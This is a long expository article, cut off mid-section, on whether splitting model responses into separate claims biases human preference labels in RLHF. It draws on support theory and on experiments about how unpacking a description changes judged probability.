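# Does splitting model responses into claims bias human preference labels? Support theory and the evidence from annotation

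## Preference labels and the splitting of responses into claims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and record which one is better, and the developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. Long responses are hard to compare, so some researchers have begun to break each response into short, separate statements before anyone judges it. This step may bias the preference labels. According to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, people usually find an event more likely when its description lists the event's components. Annotators judge quality rather than probability, but a list of what a response contains might sway them too.

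### From a label to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. Next, annotators supply preferences, which the developer uses to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF contributed much to ChatGPT's success. It is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes imitating good answers and solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers now use RLHF largely for qualities that no program can check, such as style and tone.

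A preference label records which of two responses an annotator judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) reproduce a real pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second response. Nobody can tell from the label alone whether the name, the warning or the extra length decided it. Many interfaces collect more than a bare choice, and Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

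To get from labels to scores, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the scores fix how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If response A has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5, the probability that an annotator prefers A is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), which is about 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 0.73. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half.

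Training uses the same formula to estimate unknown scores from known labels. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. The best-fitting difference in scores is 1 if 73 annotators in 100 prefer A, but 0.41 if only 60 do. The difference shrinks by the same amount whether those 13 annotators changed their minds because of something in the responses or because of the screen layout.

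Developers then train the language model to raise these scores. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained only to raise its score can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. The penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but does not correct the labels.

Lambert lists several known biases in preference labels, including a preference for long answers, a preference for certain formatting, and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. Lambert describes the effect of small interface changes as "not well-studied". Replacing paragraphs with a list of statements is a larger change.

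### Claims and how a language model extracts them

Here, a claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information from a longer response. Researchers also call these "atomic claims" or "atomic facts". Splitting text into claims comes from automatic fact-checking, where, as *DecMetrics* (2025) describes it, a system splits a text into claims, checks each one against outside sources and combines the results into a verdict on the whole text. The dataset in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) contains 500 answers and 4,956 claims, or about ten per answer.

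A language model usually does the splitting, following written instructions. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 one sentence at a time, with a few worked examples to imitate. One sentence in the paper, about an actor, yields four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his feature debut. The count can be a little arbitrary. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a sentence about what a driver has to do becomes four claims, including that the driver must have ideas about what to do and that the driver must have his or her *own* ideas about what to do. The second contains the first, so the four claims state only three distinct requirements.

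Different instructions produce different lists of claims. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) tells the model not to omit any fact. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) asks the model for 8 to 15 claims, or up to 20 for a rich response, written in its own words and without transitions or repetitions. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows at most four claims per sentence and ten in all. The model must copy each statement word for word, even if it is implausible or contradictory, so that the later check applies to what the response actually asserted. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a research tool that shows claims to readers, requires each claim to be indivisible, checkable and faithful to the source text.

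So the number of claims depends partly on the response and partly on the person who wrote the prompt. This affects at least fact-checking. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several extraction methods on the same set of biographies and found that they produced different numbers of claims and different factuality scores for the same text. However, those scores are calculated by dividing by the number of claims, so they naturally change with it. This result doesn't show whether a person's preference would change too.

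### Why researchers split responses, and what they do with the claims

One argument for splitting is that single claims are easier to read and compare than full responses. Shi and colleagues argue that annotators given two long responses may skim, forget what they read in the first by the time they finish the second, or fail to match passages that deal with the same point. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *RLAIF-V* about models that act as judges, saying that a full response mixes several statements, which makes the wrong one harder to find.

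From there, practice divides into two formats, and they need separate names because the evidence on them differs.

In the first, *claims shown*, annotators see the list of claims but give one overall preference. Shi and colleagues' interface, DxHF, works this way. The annotator decides, perhaps without realizing it, how much each claim should count.

In the second, *parts scored*, annotators rate each claim, sentence or criterion, and a formula combines the ratings. Yu and colleagues apply this procedure to systems that answer questions about images, though they use a model as the scorer instead of a person. A language model splits each response into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", into a yes-or-no question. A second model, given the image, assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". If "no" is more likely, the claim counts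 as rejected. A response's score is minus the number of its rejected claims, and the higher-scoring response in a pair is labeled as preferred.

Human judges agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs that Yu and colleagues built by having a model judge claims separately, against 66.7% when the same model judged whole responses. The gain is large, but the task suits the method, because the aim was to find factual errors in image descriptions and a count of errors measures that almost directly. It would be a poorer guide to whether an answer is relevant or well put. Counting errors also favours responses that make fewer claims, since they have fewer chances to be wrong. To guard against a length bias, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the winner was too short, until the average lengths of winners and losers differed by less than a word.

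Some formats fall between judging a response as a whole and scoring its parts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in two responses, then chose one response overall with those marks in view. They judged parts of each response, as annotators do when scoring parts, but made the overall choice themselves instead of having it calculated by a formula.

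### An example: bread in the fridge

One small case will serve throughout. A user asks why bread goes stale faster in a fridge. Response A reads:

After baking, the starch in bread recrystallises and draws water out of the gluten. This recrystallisation is a main cause of staling, and it happens faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature. Bread therefore goes hard faster in a fridge, even if it loses no more water there.

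Response B opens with the same three sentences and goes on:

The French chemist Boussingault studied staling in the nineteenth century. A fridge slows the growth of mould, and sourdough stays free of mould longer than plain wheat bread. A plastic bag keeps in more moisture than a paper one and, if sealed, stops bread from going stale in the fridge.

An extractor might turn the two responses into these claims:

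| | Claim | Appears in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recrystallising starch is a main cause of staling. | A and B | true, relevant |
| 2 | Recrystallising starch draws water out of the gluten. | A and B | true, relevant |
| 3 | Starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature. | A and B | true, relevant |
| 4 | Bread goes hard faster in a fridge even if it loses no more water there. | A and B | true, relevant |
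| 5 | The French chemist Boussingault studied staling in the nineteenth century. | B | true, marginal |
| 6 | A fridge slows the growth of mould. | B | true, marginal |
| 7 | Sourdough bread stays free of mould longer than plain wheat bread. | B | true, marginal |
| 8 | A plastic bag keeps in more moisture than a paper bag. | B | true, marginal |
| 9 | A sealed plastic bag stops bread from going stale in the fridge. | B | false |

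Most of the facts come from *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread* by Alpers, Kerpes and colleagues (2021), who kept shop-bought loaves for ten days under household conditions. In a plastic bag, wheat bread firmed by 0.41 newtons a day at about 8 °C and by 0.29 newtons a day at about 22 °C, while losing nearly the same amount of moisture (3.1% and 3.5%). These results support claim 4 and refute claim 9, since after ten days in its bag in the fridge the wheat bread was more than four times as firm as at the start. The same bread lost 10.3% of its moisture in a paper bag. In plastic, it grew visible mould by the fourth or fifth day at room temperature and none in the fridge, while a rye and wheat sourdough lasted until the tenth day or beyond. Boussingault's work appears in *New and Stale Bread*, an 1881 magazine note.

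A is the better answer because everything B adds is irrelevant or wrong. An annotator could still prefer B because it is longer and looks better informed, and its one error is in the second half of its last sentence, where a tired reader will easily miss it.

Splitting could lead that annotator to favour either response. Putting claim 9 on its own line may make the error easier to catch, which favours A. But the annotator also sees nine lines for B and only four for A, which favours B if a longer list looks like a fuller answer. If the claims are scored separately, the result depends largely on the formula. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, A scores 0 and B scores −1 if the scorer catches the error, so A wins. Under a rule that counted accepted claims, B would win by eight points to four.

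Suppose one group of annotators reads A and B as ordinary paragraphs, and another group reads the same statements split into four claims for A and nine for B. The splitting itself might shift the preference label because a list reads differently from a paragraph. The number of claims alone might also shift it, so that B would gain or lose if an extractor cut the same text into twelve claims instead of nine. Such a shift is a *claim-count effect*. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility directly with the content held fixed, so the answer has to come from theory and from experiments on related questions. It has to cover both the direction of any shift and whether the shifted labels would make better or worse training data.

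## Support theory and its formulas

In standard probability theory, an event has one probability regardless of how someone describes it. If the incumbent in an election is a Democrat, "the incumbent wins" and "the Democratic candidate wins" describe the same outcome, so they must have the same probability. People's judgements often break this rule. By the late 1970s, psychologists had found that people could rate an event as more probable when its description was more detailed.

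In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) attached probability to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses, instead of to the events themselves. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" are two hypotheses about the same event, and a person may give them different probabilities. The theory describes how people make these judgments without claiming that the judgments are correct.

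### Support and the ratio formula

Each hypothesis A has a level of support, s(A), which is a number standing for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain that support can come from data, such as the homicide rate, or from an impression. Someone judging whether Jim studies engineering might go by how closely Jim's personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student. The judged probability is then a share of the total support:

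P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the probability that A rather than B is true, assuming exactly one of them is. A is the focal hypothesis, the one people are asked about, and B is the alternative. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with s(A) in place of exp(r_A).

Only the ratio of the two supports matters, so doubling both does not change the probability. New evidence can raise the support for both A and B, even though B must become less probable if A becomes more probable. Koehler and colleagues invented a student, Lisa, who is known to major in a social science, subscribes to *Time* magazine and likes to keep up with the news. These details fit economics, political science, psychology and sociology about equally well, so they can raise the support for all four.

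### Two inequalities

Let H be "homicide", H1 "homicide by an acquaintance" and H2 "homicide by a stranger". H is a packed description, and "H1 or H2" is an unpacked description of the same event. Support theory orders their supports like this:

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

Under the left-hand inequality, a packed description gets no more support than its unpacked version when a person judges each as a single item. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call this implicit subadditivity. Under the right-hand inequality, explicit subadditivity, an unpacked description such as "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" gets no more support when a person judges it as a single item than its two components get in total when the person judges them separately.

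The 1994 theory contained only the first of these inequalities and treated the two quantities on the right as equal. Rottenstreich and Tversky added the second in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s(H) is 3, s(H1 or H2) is 4, and s(H1) and s(H2) are 2.5 each. Listing the components raises support from 3 to 4, and judging them separately and adding the results raises it to 5. The first inequality has a counterpart in both annotation formats. The second has one only when annotators score the parts, because annotators who are shown the claims still judge the list as a single item. If judgements of quality behave like judgements of probability, scoring the parts could therefore produce a larger shift than showing the claims.

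It also follows that comparing a whole with the sum of its parts can't show how merely seeing a list affects people's judgments. The supports could just as well be 3, 3 and 5. Listing the components would then have no effect, and the entire gap would come from judging them separately. This is a real possibility, because the evidence for the first inequality is weaker. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted implicit subadditivity in three problems and observed it in two, including the homicide problem.

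### Two hypotheses

If accidental death has a support of 6, the probability of homicide rather than an accident is 3 / (3 + 6), or 0.33, with the packed description. With the unpacked description, it is 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.40. Unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its probability by about seven percentage points, although the evidence is the same.

If the question is about accidental death instead, homicide becomes the alternative. The judged probability of an accident is 6 / (6 + 3), or 0.67, when the alternative is "homicide", and 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.60, when it is "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". So unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the focal hypothesis, even though the description of that hypothesis hasn't changed.

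The two answers still sum to one, at 0.33 and 0.67 with the packed description and 0.40 and 0.60 with the unpacked one. Koehler and Tversky's formula guarantees this because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it. This property, called complementarity, holds however distorted the supports are, so the wording can influence the answers even when they sum to one. Complementarity requires both questions to use the same descriptions. If one group judges "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" against an accident (0.40) and another judges an accident against plain "homicide" (0.67), the total is 1.07.

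How much unpacking shifts a probability depends on the starting point. Unpacking changed the ratio of homicide to accident from 3:6 to 4:6, which multiplied the odds by four thirds. If accidental death had a support of 60 instead of 6, the same change would raise the probability of homicide from 0.048 to 0.063, or by about 1.5 percentage points. The wording matters most when the two sides have similar support. If both sides are unpacked, only the difference in their proportional gains matters. For example, if "accidental death" becomes "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, or in some other accident" and its support also rises by a third, from 6 to 8, the probability of homicide is 4 / (4 + 8), or 0.33, the same as before either side was unpacked.

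Complementarity also helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that people overrate whatever a question asks them about. If they did, the two answers would sum to more than one even when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked one group of medical students how likely a patient was to survive a hospital stay and another group how likely the patient was to die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. Complementarity doesn't always hold, though. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below one for pairs of hypotheses, and revised the formula so that it can treat the focal hypothesis differently from the alternative. Their version predicted people's answers more accurately than the original, so the simple ratio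 is best taken as a good first approximation.

### The discount on an unlisted remainder

When there are more than two possibilities, a question usually names one and groups the rest together as the "residual hypothesis". Koehler and colleagues told people that a student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked how likely it was that the student majored in one of these, such as economics. The residual hypothesis is then "not economics", which covers the other three majors without listing them.

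By the two inequalities, the residual gets at most the sum of the supports of its components. Koehler and colleagues measure the shortfall with a discount weight, w. If A is economics and B, C and D are the other majors, then

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)), with w between 0 and 1

A weight w of 1 means the unlisted majors count in full, and a weight of 0.5 means they keep half their support. Suppose each of the four majors has a support of 2. With w at 1, the probability of economics is 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25, and the four probabilities total 1. With w at 0.5, it is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.40. The other majors gain in the same way when each is the focal hypothesis, so the four probabilities total 1.6. Each probability is sensible on its own, so the excess is visible only in the total.

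If w were a constant, the strength of the evidence would make no difference to this total, because raising every support by the same factor would cancel out. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w falls as the support for the focal hypothesis rises:

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than 0

The reasoning is that people with strong evidence for psychology don't bother to think through which majors "not psychology" includes. When the evidence is weak, they are more likely to consider the other majors one by one, and those majors keep more of their support.

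Suppose that b is 0.1 and that all four majors have equal support. As that support grows, the probabilities change as follows:

| Support for each major | Weight w on the remainder | Probability of each major | Total of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.82 |

All four probabilities rise together, although each ought to stay at 0.25 throughout because nothing in the evidence favours one major over another. This is the enhancement effect, in which evidence that fits every hypothesis raises the judged probability of each. Koehler and colleagues compare it to a mystery novel in which every suspect looks guiltier as the story goes on.

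The linear form also implies that the strongest hypothesis gains most. Suppose psychology has a support of 6 and the other three majors have 2 each, with b still at 0.1. Psychology has half of all the support, but its judged probability is 6 / (6 + 0.4 × 6), or 0.71. Each of the others has a sixth of the support, or 0.17, and a judged probability of 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 10), or 0.20. Asking about the majors one at a time therefore adds 21 percentage points to psychology and three to each of the others.

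The value of b depends on the scale on which people rate support, and the formula fails once s(A) exceeds 1/b because the weight becomes negative. An illustrative value of 0.1 is close to the 0.107 that Koehler and colleagues estimated for one set of judgements about majors, in which people rated support from 0 to 10. The straight line fitted those judgements clearly better than a constant weight did, but for two crime stories a statistical test couldn't rule out that b was zero.

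A single weight for the whole remainder also hides differences within it. Brenner and Koehler give each unlisted component its own weight, so one major might keep 90% of its support inside "not economics" while another keeps 30%. The overall w is then the average of these weights, weighted by each component's support. Brenner and Koehler don't assume that anyone does this discounting deliberately. The weights describe a judgement of the whole remainder in terms of components that someone else has separated.

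This discounting could matter for claims because lists of claims are often incomplete. An extractor that stops at ten claims omits part of a long response. If people judge quality the way they judge probability, annotators would give the listed claims too much weight and the omitted material too little.

### Why a list would raise support

Support theorists give two reasons why unpacking should raise support. The first is that it can remind people of possibilities they forgot. Someone who considers how a trial might end without a guilty verdict may think of an acquittal but forget about a hung jury. The description "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" mentions both, so the hung jury's support is added to the total.

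The second is attention. A possibility that a person already had in mind can carry more weight because the description mentions it. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai distinguish the two in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, noting that even if a list reminds nobody of anything, its items become more salient and their support rises. Redelmeier and colleagues asked each physician how likely a heart patient was to survive for one of four periods, such as more than a year but less than ten. The average probabilities for the four periods added up to 164%. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because a physician may overlook a rare disease but would hardly forget that a patient who survives the first year might live for five.

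When annotators have the full text of a response, unpacking should still affect their judgments through attention. In the bread example, suppose an annotator knows that response B contains exactly one false statement and has to judge whether it is in the first three sentences or the last three. A packed description would be "the error is in the last three sentences". An unpacked one would be "the error is in the statement about Boussingault, about mould in a fridge, about sourdough, about moisture in bags or about staling in a sealed bag". Both describe the same text, which is all on the screen. The unpacked description can't add a possibility that the annotator couldn't already see, but it can make each of the five statements stand out as a place where something might be wrong. Support theory therefore still predicts that annotators will judge it more probable than the packed one.

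Memory still has some effect, since a list could remind an annotator of a sentence they read a minute earlier and forgot. This effect should be small for short responses like A and B and larger for responses that run to several screens. It should also shrink if the annotator can easily look back at the text.

Koehler and colleagues suggest another reason why having all the information isn't enough. In their account, people faced with a remainder first blend its members into one composite, then judge how well the evidence fits it. The composite keeps features that most members share but tends to lose a feature that only one has. Suppose a burglar must have carried heavy goods and one of several suspects has a bad back. People use that clue when asked about that suspect, but when the suspect is just one of "the others", the composite may have no bad back and the clue goes unused. In one of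 their experiments, the question named all the alternative majors and the probabilities still totalled more than one, which forgetting can't easily explain. An annotator who reads nine statements and forms a single impression might lose the one false statement in a similar way, though Koehler and colleagues studied only judgements of probability.

A third possible cause is that people assume a questioner would not mention a possibility without a reason, and so take the mention as evidence. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute but doubt that it explains everything, partly because the physicians in their study knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes for the same patient. Annotators could easily draw the same inference from a list of claims, since listing a claim suggests that someone thought it worth checking. Having the full text would not prevent this.

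The shift isn't guaranteed to be upward. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that unpacking can make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. Extra detail makes a description harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. An annotator with the full text on the screen is in a similar position, because the list of claims reminds them of little but still adds reading. Attention to the claims would then raise support while the added difficulty lowered it, and the formulas don't determine which effect is stronger.

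## Experiments on unpacked probabilities

Two experiments on death from natural causes gave opposite results. In one, which Tversky and Koehler discuss in *Support Theory*, people judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to cancer (18%), a heart attack (22%) or some other natural cause (33%). These add up to 73%, but other participants asked about "a natural cause" said 58%. In the other, by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause".

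The experiments differ in two ways. In the first, people judged the components one at a time and the researchers added up the judgments, while in the second, people judged a list as a single item. The components also differ, since cancer and heart attacks are common causes of death and asthma and flu are much rarer. Other experiments suggest that both differences matter.

### Where unpacking raised the judgement

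The 15-point gap between 58% and 73% is the usual evidence for explicit subadditivity. However, nobody in that experiment judged "cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause" as a single item, so implicit subadditivity could account for a small part of the gap. Most of the well-known results have the same limitation.

Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar gap among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also gave probabilities for appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%. The second group gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses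 and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

The researchers had told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. The extra 19 points therefore had to come from the other two diagnoses, and gastroenteritis dropped from 31% to 16% because the form described the alternatives in more detail. Redelmeier and colleagues consider both reminding and attention possible causes. Attention seems more likely, at least for appendicitis, because appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that spot.

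People may also start by dividing the probability evenly among the options on the form and then adjust only part of the way. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) credits this idea, the "ignorance prior", to Fox and Rottenstreich. An even split gives "none of the above" 33% on the short form, where it is one option of three, and 67% on the long form, where the same possibilities take up four options of six. The doctors' answers were also higher on the long form (69%) than on the short form (50%). An even split depends only on the number of options, so if it contributed to the result, it is the nearest thing in these experiments to a claim-count effect.

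Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, repeated the design by post with Dutch general practitioners, 86 of whom replied. For each of three patients, the short form listed two diagnoses and "other", and the long form split "other" into three more diagnoses and a smaller "other". The doctors marked each probability on a printed line, so their answers could total more than 100%. The comparison was again between a packed description and a sum, and for all three patients the four parts of "other" added up to more than "other" did when doctors judged it as a whole.

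The largest excess came from the 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv whose four survival estimates, as mentioned earlier, added up to 164%. The patient was a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack. Each physician judged only one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
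| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the total is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194% is well above 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues also compared the answers with published survival figures and found that every group had overestimated its outcome. This is evidence of explicit subadditivity, since each physician judged one part and left the rest unlisted.

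Studies have repeatedly found that when people judge three or more possibilities separately, their estimates add up to more than 100%. Brenner and Koehler cite studies since 1974 that found this in experts and non-experts, for both probabilities and relative frequencies. Tversky and Koehler found a larger excess for probabilities than for frequencies, so people seem to do better when they estimate how many cases in a group would turn out a certain way.

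There is much less evidence that a list raises the judgement when people judge it as a single item. It comes mainly from Rottenstreich and Tversky's homicide problem, described earlier, and their trial problem, in which one group judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median answer was higher. This is implicit subadditivity, but in both problems the list may have reminded people of a possibility, such as a hung jury or, for homicide by an acquaintance, a crime of passion. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky explained the results this way.

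Another experiment measured a choice instead of a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto a description of a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and a headache. The patient had had lupus, an autoimmune disease, for 15 years and took a steroid for it every day. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. One version then named only sinusitis, while the other named sinusitis and four more, including a brain infection and bleeding inside the skull. Students who read the long version recommended a CAT scan of the head more often (32%) than those who read the short one (20%).

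These students read a list and made one decision, without estimating a probability. This is closer to implicit than to explicit subadditivity, and it resembles what annotators do when they see claims and choose a response. But the comparison isn't a clean test of unpacking. The short version named sinusitis, so it wasn't fully packed. Sinusitis doesn't normally call for a scan, and its prominence there may explain some of the gap. The four extra diagnoses were also all serious disorders inside the skull, and nobody knows whether four trivial ones would have had any effect. The experiment shows that a list can change a decision, but the content of this list gave the students a reason to decide differently.

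A change in an estimate doesn't always change the decision. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel, unpacking raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions but had no direct effect on switching from the plane to the train.

### Where unpacking changed nothing or lowered the judgement

Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested lists directly in 2001, with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One of their eight problems described Sarah, an energetic and happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets". A second group judged how likely it was that she "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third saw "horses" in place of "tarantulas". All three questions are about the same event, since tarantulas and horses are both types of pets, but only the tarantula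 is a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

Two more groups first spent a minute studying a list of words for a memory test. The list included either "tarantulas" or "horses", and these students then answered the packed question. They had the example fresh in mind, but it wasn't part of what they judged. The average judgements, over the seven problems that the researchers kept, were:

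| Question | Typical example | Atypical example |
|---|---|---|
| Names the example | 57.3 | 44.6 |
| Packed, after studying the example | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Packed, with nothing studied | 56.2 | 56.2 |

Naming a typical example raised the average by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, though an analysis that compared problems instead of students gave weak evidence of a small rise. This result is consistent with support theory, which allows the average to stay the same. Naming an atypical example lowered the average by almost 12 points. This drop, called implicit superadditivity, contradicts the theory.

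Studying an example beforehand made no difference, whether the example was typical or atypical. So being reminded of horses isn't enough to lower the judgement, and the question has to mention them. This is some evidence against the idea that lists work mainly through memory. However, the students may have already thought of the typical examples and dismissed the atypical ones as irrelevant, in which case a reminder would have had little effect.

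Hadjichristidis and colleagues spelled out the alternative in every question, in this case "as opposed to loving all pets", to keep students from thinking that "horses or some other types of pets" meant an unusual set of pets. Students who read it that way would be judging a different event, so a lower answer would not be a mistake. The researchers accept that the example influences how people interpret the category, but argue that this is how people normally judge categories and not a quirk of the wording. They also report that they consistently failed to find implicit subadditivity in a series of earlier studies, even with typical examples.

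In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern. Unpacking an event into typical components had no effect on its judged probability, but unpacking it into atypical ones lowered the judgement. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Rottenstreich had helped to develop support theory, so the result can't be attributed to the theory's opponents.

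Their explanation is that people interpret both descriptions narrowly. People asked about "a disease" think of a few typical fatal diseases, while those asked about pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease think mostly of the three listed. The listed diseases replace the typical ones, whereas in support theory they would be added to them. Listing a typical example changes nothing because people would have thought of it anyway.

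On this account, an atypical component can also raise the judgement if it has more support than the one it replaces. In a later paper on diverse examples, Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that Sloman and colleagues confirmed this prediction too. The later paper also reports that the same predictions held for judgements other than probability, when people estimated how long a task would take and how much they would spend.

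Support theory in its original form can't produce the drop, because everything a person considers adds support or leaves it unchanged. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest a small change to the theory, in which people might average the support of the components instead of adding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two common causes of death have a support of 8 each and asthma has a support of 1. Adding asthma to the list raises the total from 16 to 17 but lowers the average from 8 to 5.7.

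An experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, described by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, provides some evidence for averaging. Participants read about Linda, a single, outspoken and socially conscious woman. "Linda is a journalist" got more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second must be true whenever the first is. This reversal did not occur when people judged the probability that a randomly selected American had a given job. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda or Sarah, and add when they judge by frequency, as they might for the outcomes of a trial. Researchers have found a similar split between adding and averaging in judgements of value.

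*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* explains the drop differently, using the mathematics of quantum theory, in which different routes to the same conclusion can strengthen or weaken one another through interference. In this model, a question that mentions an unlikely cause such as pneumonia leads people to the conclusion by an indirect and difficult route, which lowers the judgement. But the interference term can be positive or negative, so the model can fit a rise as well as a drop, which makes it less useful for predicting the direction in a new case.

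The choice of examples affects probability judgments even when the examples' typicality and support are the same. In four experiments with a total of 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of diverse ones. For example, people judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". The cities were matched in pairs for typicality and support. Overall, people gave higher probabilities for the diverse lists, perhaps because three scattered cities bring more of Europe to mind than three eastern ones, which keep attention on one part of the continent.

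The first of these experiments, a pilot with 86 people, also included packed descriptions. Their average judgement was higher than that of the similar lists and lower than that of the diverse ones. This ordering is only suggestive, because each group had about 30 people and the researchers hadn't predicted where the packed descriptions would fall. But both kinds of list had the same number of examples, so length can't explain why the diverse lists got higher judgements.

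However, typicality can't be the only reason why lists lower judgements. In Redden and Frederick's six studies, extra detail often lowered judgements, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. Sloman and colleagues' account would usually predict no change in such cases. The difficulty of taking in the detail lowers judgements while being reminded of possibilities raises them, so the two effects could cancel out in some experiments and look like no effect. This is again evidence about implicit effects, and it suggests that a list of familiar components is more likely to lower the judgement than to raise it.

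Explicit subadditivity also has exceptions. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's judgements of all the parts added up to less than 100%. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe these as two-way splits in which the components had little support. Macchi and colleagues attribute the low totals to people looking for evidence for the possibility they are asked about and paying less attention to the alternative. If people find little evidence for either, they give both a low probability. Such judgements also violate the complementarity that follows from support theory's ratio formula.

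### Random error as a rival explanation

The excess in the sum of the parts might come from errors in memory rather than from how people understand descriptions. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they consult their memories, and show that these errors don't average out.

In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting the remembered episodes in which it occurred. The person has a small probability d of misreading each episode, either missing an event that occurred or counting one that didn't. Suppose someone remembers 100 episodes, the event occurred in 20 of them, and d is 0.1. On average, the person misses 2 of the 20 and wrongly counts 8 of the other 80. The count is 18 + 8, or 26, so the estimate is 0.26 instead of 0.20. It is too high because there are more chances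 to count an event wrongly than to miss one.

If P is the probability the person would give without errors, the average estimate is

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d)P + d

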